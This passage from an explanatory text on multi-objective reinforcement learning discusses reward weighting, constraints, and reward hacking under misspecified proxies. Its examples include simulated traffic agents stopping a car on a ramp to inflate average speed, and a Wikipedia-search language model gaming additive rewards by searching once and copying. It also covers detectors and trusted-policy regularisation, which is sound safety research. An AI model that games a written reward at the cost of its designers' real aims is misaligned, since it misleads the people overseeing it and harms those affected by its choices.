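A designer who thinks income can never make up for a lost home can rank the aims instead of weighting them. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the agent finds the policies that do best on the first aim, then keeps those that do best on the second, and so on. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives learning algorithms for this and proves that they converge.

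The drawback is that lower-ranked aims rarely count, because they matter only when plans tie exactly on the higher ones. If the authority puts homes first, that aim alone decides for coal, the only one of the three original plans that displaces nobody. Wind emits 4% as much as coal but loses because it displaces 20 households. If the authority puts carbon first, it chooses wind over hydro and gives up $30M to save 30 kilotonnes, or $1,000 a tonne.

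Strict priority also works poorly with standard algorithms. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe earlier approaches as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. They also note that some agents never reached their goal.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) softens the ranking by keeping every action within a small tolerance of the best on the higher aims. With carbon as the second aim, the authority would build the wind farm if the tolerance were 20 households and the coal plant if it were 19. The tolerance therefore affects the choice much as a weight would. An agent that gives up the full tolerance at each of twenty decisions may also lose twenty times that amount overall.

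### Weights that change during training

A designer can also change weights on a schedule. For the self-driving cars in the previous section, the crash penalty could start small and rise once the cars have learned to drive. This schedule is an aid to learning, because only the final weights would matter if the agent always found the best policy. The rising UK carbon value is different, because it changes with the date of the emission and reflects a judgement about how much a tonne emitted later should cost.

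Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust weights automatically while training language models. Their main tests reward an 8-billion-parameter model for correct, short and clear answers to maths problems. One method looks at each reward's gradient, the direction in which training would change the model to increase that reward. It raises the weight on a reward if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. These are the results with GRPO, averaged over the best trade-offs that each run found:

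| Weights | Correct | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Adjusted from gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

The weight on brevity fell from a third to about a fifth, with most of the difference going to accuracy, yet the answers were shorter than with any of the fixed weights. Lu and colleagues think models learn brevity quickly and then need little further pressure. But in another experiment with different training settings, fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity reached 83.7%, 650 tokens and 97.0%. The gain in the table may therefore be due as much to the training settings as to the moving weights.

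Lu and colleagues' other method keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a larger number when the model finds a new trade-off. Under standard GRPO that number should cancel out, just as doubling every weight does. The small, inconsistent differences they report for this method under GRPO may be due to chance.

With two other models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and both methods gave limited gains. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers, which can't be determined from gradients. The gradient method is meant for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and it sets weights according to what the model can still learn. A public planner that set its weights this way might neglect displaced households simply because income was easier to improve.

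A multiplier can keep adjusting after training ends. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, leave a trained agent unchanged but make actions with high predicted costs less likely. They update the strength of this correction after each episode, based on that episode's cost. Average costs fell in all five test environments, but final returns also fell in four. The correction starts at zero, so it provides no protection in the first episode, and Kwon and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget.

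### Someone still chooses the limit

A limit can seem more neutral than a price, particularly when an engineer copies it from a permit or a law. But every limit implies a price, which the final multiplier reveals. For limits on average emissions in the power example, the prices are:

| Limit | Plans the agent mixes | Price of tightening, per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Above 500 kilotonnes | Coal only | $0 |
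| Between 50 and 500 | Coal and hydro | $22 |
| Between 20 and 50 | Hydro and wind | $1,000 |
| Below 20 | No plan complies | No finite price |

Moving the limit from 51 kilotonnes to 49 raises the price from $22 to $1,000. An official who accepts $190 as the social cost of carbon should find a limit of 40 too strict and a limit of 100 too loose, because at 100 further cuts would cost much less than the damage they prevent. The carbon limit also doesn't restrict other harms. With a limit of 100 kilotonnes per plant, the agent builds the reservoir and displaces 400 households. If the authority adds a limit of 50 displaced households, only the wind option meets both limits, and the region gives up $30M of income.

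A better argument for limits, from Ramirez and colleagues, is that people can check them. Anyone can see whether a plant emitted more than 100 kilotonnes, and raising the limit to 150 is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty can pass as routine tuning. The check still depends on accurate measurement. The GCAM-Gym run with the faulty reading of −0.66 °C would have satisfied a rule that warming must stay below 2 °C.

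The authority also has to decide what happens when no plan complies. With a limit of 10 kilotonnes, the agent switches to wind once the multiplier passes $1,000 a tonne. Wind still emits 20 kilotonnes, so the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely, by ten cents a tonne at every step. Ramirez and colleagues treat endless growth as a useful sign that nothing can satisfy the limit. Roy and colleagues produced it deliberately by forbidding an agent to touch the ground, and the multiplier grew until training collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they always sum to one. This keeps training stable, but an impossible limit still can't be met.

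Another safeguard is a ceiling on the multiplier, but this turns the limit back into a fixed penalty. With a ceiling of $500 a tonne, the agent would choose hydro, which emits five times the 10-kilotonne limit, because wind scores highest only above $1,000. An authority that wants a different result has to give the agent other instructions beforehand, which could be to pick the plan with the lowest emissions, relax whichever limit matters least, or propose nothing and refer the decision to a person.

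## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect penalty

Penalties and limits depend on the quantities they use, and a flawed reward can do more harm when the planner is better. Suppose the power authority values avoiding emissions at $190 a tonne and avoiding displacement at $100,000 a household, but its reward leaves households out. A weak planner that knows only about coal and wind picks wind. A stronger planner also finds the hydro plan. An even stronger one finds a taller dam that would earn $110M, emit 50 kilotonnes and displace 1,500 households.

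| Plans the planner can find | Choice | Written reward | Value at the authority's real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, wind | Wind | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Coal, wind, hydro | Hydro | 80.5 | 40.5 |
| Coal, wind, hydro, taller dam | Taller dam | 100.5 | −49.5 |

Each improvement in the planner raises the reward and makes the result worse. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while doing badly on what the designer wanted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether stronger agents do more of it.

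### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues gave every task two rewards. The agent trained on a proxy, and the researchers judged the result by a "true" reward that the agent never saw. They used four simulations:

- **Traffic:** The agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
- **Pandemic:** The agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID-19 restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
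- **Insulin:** Every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **River Raid:** The agent flies a plane in an Atari game.

Each proxy had one of three faults. A proxy with a wrong weight includes the right quantities but values them in the wrong proportions. A proxy with a wrong quantity uses a different measure of what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a wrong scope measures too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

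The main test varied the size of the agents' neural networks. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell abruptly because agents past a certain size behaved differently.

| Fault | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
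| Wrong weight | Traffic: penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Wrong weight | Traffic: penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong weight | Pandemic: penalty for illness too small | No | No |
| Wrong weight | River Raid: penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Wrong quantity | Traffic: average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong quantity | Pandemic: no political cost | Yes | Yes |
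| Wrong quantity | River Raid: added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Wrong quantity | Insulin: health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |
| Wrong scope | Traffic: speed measured only near the ramp | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, and four of those five produced a sudden shift. The five were one of the four proxies with a wrong weight, three of the four with a wrong quantity, and the only one with a wrong scope.

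Theory offers some support for the idea that wrong weights are safer, since an ideal agent with the right quantities and wrong weights still ends up on the Pareto front. The experiments add little evidence, because a split at least as uneven as one in four against three in four would occur by chance nearly half the time even if the type of fault made no difference. Pan and colleagues also chose how wrong to make each weight, and larger errors might have done more damage. Nine hand-picked cases can show that each fault can cause failure, but not how often it does.

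Longer training also makes optimisation stronger. In River Raid, longer training under the wrong weight did harm, although larger networks did not. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued.

Pan and colleagues also let the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, and gave the pandemic agent better information by testing more of the population. The true reward fell for the traffic agent and tended to fall slightly for the pandemic agent. These two results fit the idea of stronger optimisation less well, because neither agent clearly scored better on its proxy.

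### What the larger networks did

On the highway ramp, smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and merging holds everyone to 20 metres per second, while stopping the ramp car lets the others do 22. Stopping it raises the average speed from 20 to about 21. Over a two-kilometre trip, merging takes everyone 100 seconds. If the ramp car stays put and the simulation counts its journey as one hour, the average journey takes 258 seconds. A stranded car can lower the speed proxy only so far, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its delay can raise the average journey time without limit.

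The pandemic agent's proxy penalised damage to health and the economy but not political damage. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the formulas for these simulations, which they also used to test their EARS method. The political cost term subtracts 10 points for raising restrictions by one level when nobody is infected, the same penalty as for having the entire population critically ill for one time step. The proxy subtracts 0.02 for the change itself and at most 0.1 per step for the restrictions. Someone who thinks the 10-point penalty is far too high could reasonably prefer the larger network's plan.

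The insulin result also depends on whose values the true reward represents. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall.

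The sudden shifts are the most worrying result for anyone who tests small agents before deploying large ones. A designer who had seen several small networks merge successfully would have had little warning that a larger one would park on the ramp.

### Why high correlation did not prevent failure

Failures like these can occur even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs, once for an agent in the first 1% of training and once for the agent with the best proxy score. Most of the correlations were strongly positive. They were lower after training but still high, and only the ramp agent rewarded for average speed had a negative one.

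In the power example, the reward without households has a correlation of 0.83 with the authority's real values across the three original plans, mostly because both score coal very low. They rank hydro and wind in opposite orders, and only that difference affects the choice. Adding the taller dam to the list lowers the correlation to −0.29, although neither formula has changed.

How well a proxy reward correlates with the true one therefore depends on the set of outcomes considered. Optimisation changes that set, because the agent looks for outcomes with unusually high proxy scores, and these may be the ones where the proxy is wrong.

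### Detecting bad policies

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy without access to the true reward. Their detectors measure how differently a new policy acts from a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% with guessing.

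| Task and fault | Average difference, Jensen–Shannon measure | Average difference, Hellinger measure | Range of differences, Hellinger measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, wrong quantity | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing lanes, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong quantity | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

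Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector for the pandemic task is the worst for the narrowing-lanes task. A designer who doesn't know which fault a reward has can't tell which detector to use. The figures are rough, since each task has only 10 to 23 policies. The 81.0% in the first row is 17 of 21 possible pairs.

One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards with one another. By that standard, most policies were problematic under both traffic rewards with wrong weights, including the one the main results list as harmless. The count of five failures in nine therefore depends partly on how failure is defined.

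These detectors also measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how much harm it does, so a policy that was much better than the trusted one could look just as suspicious as one that parked on the ramp.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a trusted policy during training instead of afterwards. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Average speed qualifies as a proxy because, in ordinary traffic, faster cars mean shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the flaw doesn't show up in ordinary traffic.

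Their agent maximises

proxy return − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

where *r* is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy, and χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the trusted policy's. Adding a penalty like this to keep an agent near a known policy is a form of regularisation.

Suppose *r* is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the agent always does something the trusted policy does half the time, χ² is 1 and the penalty is 0.6 standard deviations. If the trusted policy does it 1% of the time, χ² is 99 and the penalty is about 6 standard deviations. If the trusted policy never does it, the penalty is infinite.

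Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares only the actions chosen in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail with a reversed version of the insulin task, in which the agent is trained on cost and judged by health. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it can eventually push blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

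Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a cost formula that charges $0.32 per unit of insulin and about $0.13 for each five-minute reading below the healthy range, but nothing for high blood sugar unless the patient dies. An agent can therefore lower the cost by giving less insulin and letting blood sugar run high.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

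| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, staying close in situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Keeping the agent close to the trusted policy, in both the situations it reached and the actions it took, prevented this and improved on that policy. The improvement was about 85% of what training on the true reward would have brought in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A likely reason is that the pandemic proxy contains no information about political cost, so the agent can avoid making things much worse but cannot learn what would make them better.

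The method also needs a trusted policy based on experience with the relevant options. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-up, the trusted pandemic policy imitates a combination of strategies that governments used. A power authority that has never built a reservoir has no such record to imitate, so the penalty would rule out good and bad reservoirs alike.

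Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a real designer can't see the true reward and so can't choose this way. Their agent instead prepares for the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and *P* is the agent's average proxy reward, this means maximising

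r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

This makes the agent much more cautious when the correlation is weak. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty's coefficient relative to the weight on the proxy is 0.48, compared with 0.44 under the earlier method. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.18, compared with 0.95.

The new method maximises worst-case reward and, as expected, had better worst-case results in the same environments. It stayed competitive on the true reward. The designer still has to pick a correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several and chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. They also found that the earlier method's agents still entered situations the trusted policy never visited, because the network that estimates the difference between policies had too little training.

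One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. It reports the weights under which the agent would do worst, which shows the designer where the policy is vulnerable. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included other terms.

Asking a language model to write a better reward doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model a detailed description written by another model that had seen the true reward's code. On their ranking test, where 1 means full agreement, the model scored 1.00 for a traffic reward that counts only average speed, the kind that can lead a car to stop on the ramp. It scored 0.17 for a reward that also covers collisions, following distance and acceleration.

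### Additive rewards in a search agent

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a similar failure in a language model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The basic reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. With F1 alone, the model searched repeatedly without getting more answers right, and training collapsed.

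Verma's additive reward therefore included four more terms, each with its own weight:

R = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − action errors

The grounding term rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed requests. All of them count whether or not the answer is right.

Around step 500, the model answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The grounding measure was about 88%, and the model made about one search per question. These figures suggest that the model searched once and copied from the results, which would earn the grounding reward and keep the penalties low. Verma's summary, however, says that the model learned to search a lot.

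Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers grew too long. After Verma doubled the length limit, it collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma's claim that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere seems too strong. If the four extra terms together could change the reward by at most 0.05, an agent that found the best policy would never give up more than 0.05 of average F1 for them. But such small terms might do little to discourage pointless searches.

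Verma's solution was to make the extra terms depend on correctness:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(grounding − cost − redundancy − action errors)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The factor in front of the brackets, which Verma calls a gate, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The idea resembles the conditioned length reward that improved results with GDPO. The following invented figures, which treat every answer as fully right or fully wrong, show how it changes the best strategy:

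| Strategy | Right answers | Total of the extra terms | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search once and copy | 20% | +0.4 | **0.60** | 0.26 |
| Search three times and compare | 35% | +0.1 | 0.45 | **0.38** |

The gate switches off penalties as well as bonuses. A wrong answer after fifty searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one, so the reward doesn't discourage long searches on questions the model can't answer. This would be much worse in a public planner. If the penalty for displacement applied only when a power plant made money, a failed project could displace any number of households without lowering the agent's reward. Verma's later design for a web-browsing agent avoids this by always applying the penalties for unsafe and repeated actions and gating only extras such as efficiency.

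The evidence that gating helped is weaker than the evidence of exploitation. When Verma removed the gate from the final system, training didn't collapse, but the results were worse. That system also included a separate change to keep the model's behaviour varied, so the gate wasn't the only thing preventing collapse. The tests that removed individual terms were incomplete. The one without grounding ran out of memory, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty, and the one without the redundancy penalty hadn't started.

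Verma compares the agent with Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters:

| Question set | Verma's agent | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 58.7% |
| HotpotQA | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| Natural Questions | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| PopQA | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Average | 28.2% | 33.9% |

Verma credits the gated reward for the two wins. But the book also reports 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions for an earlier experiment that rewrote the search tool's description, so it isn't clear how much the gate contributed to the results in this table. Two later evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per set, measured overall accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference Verma treats as unresolved.
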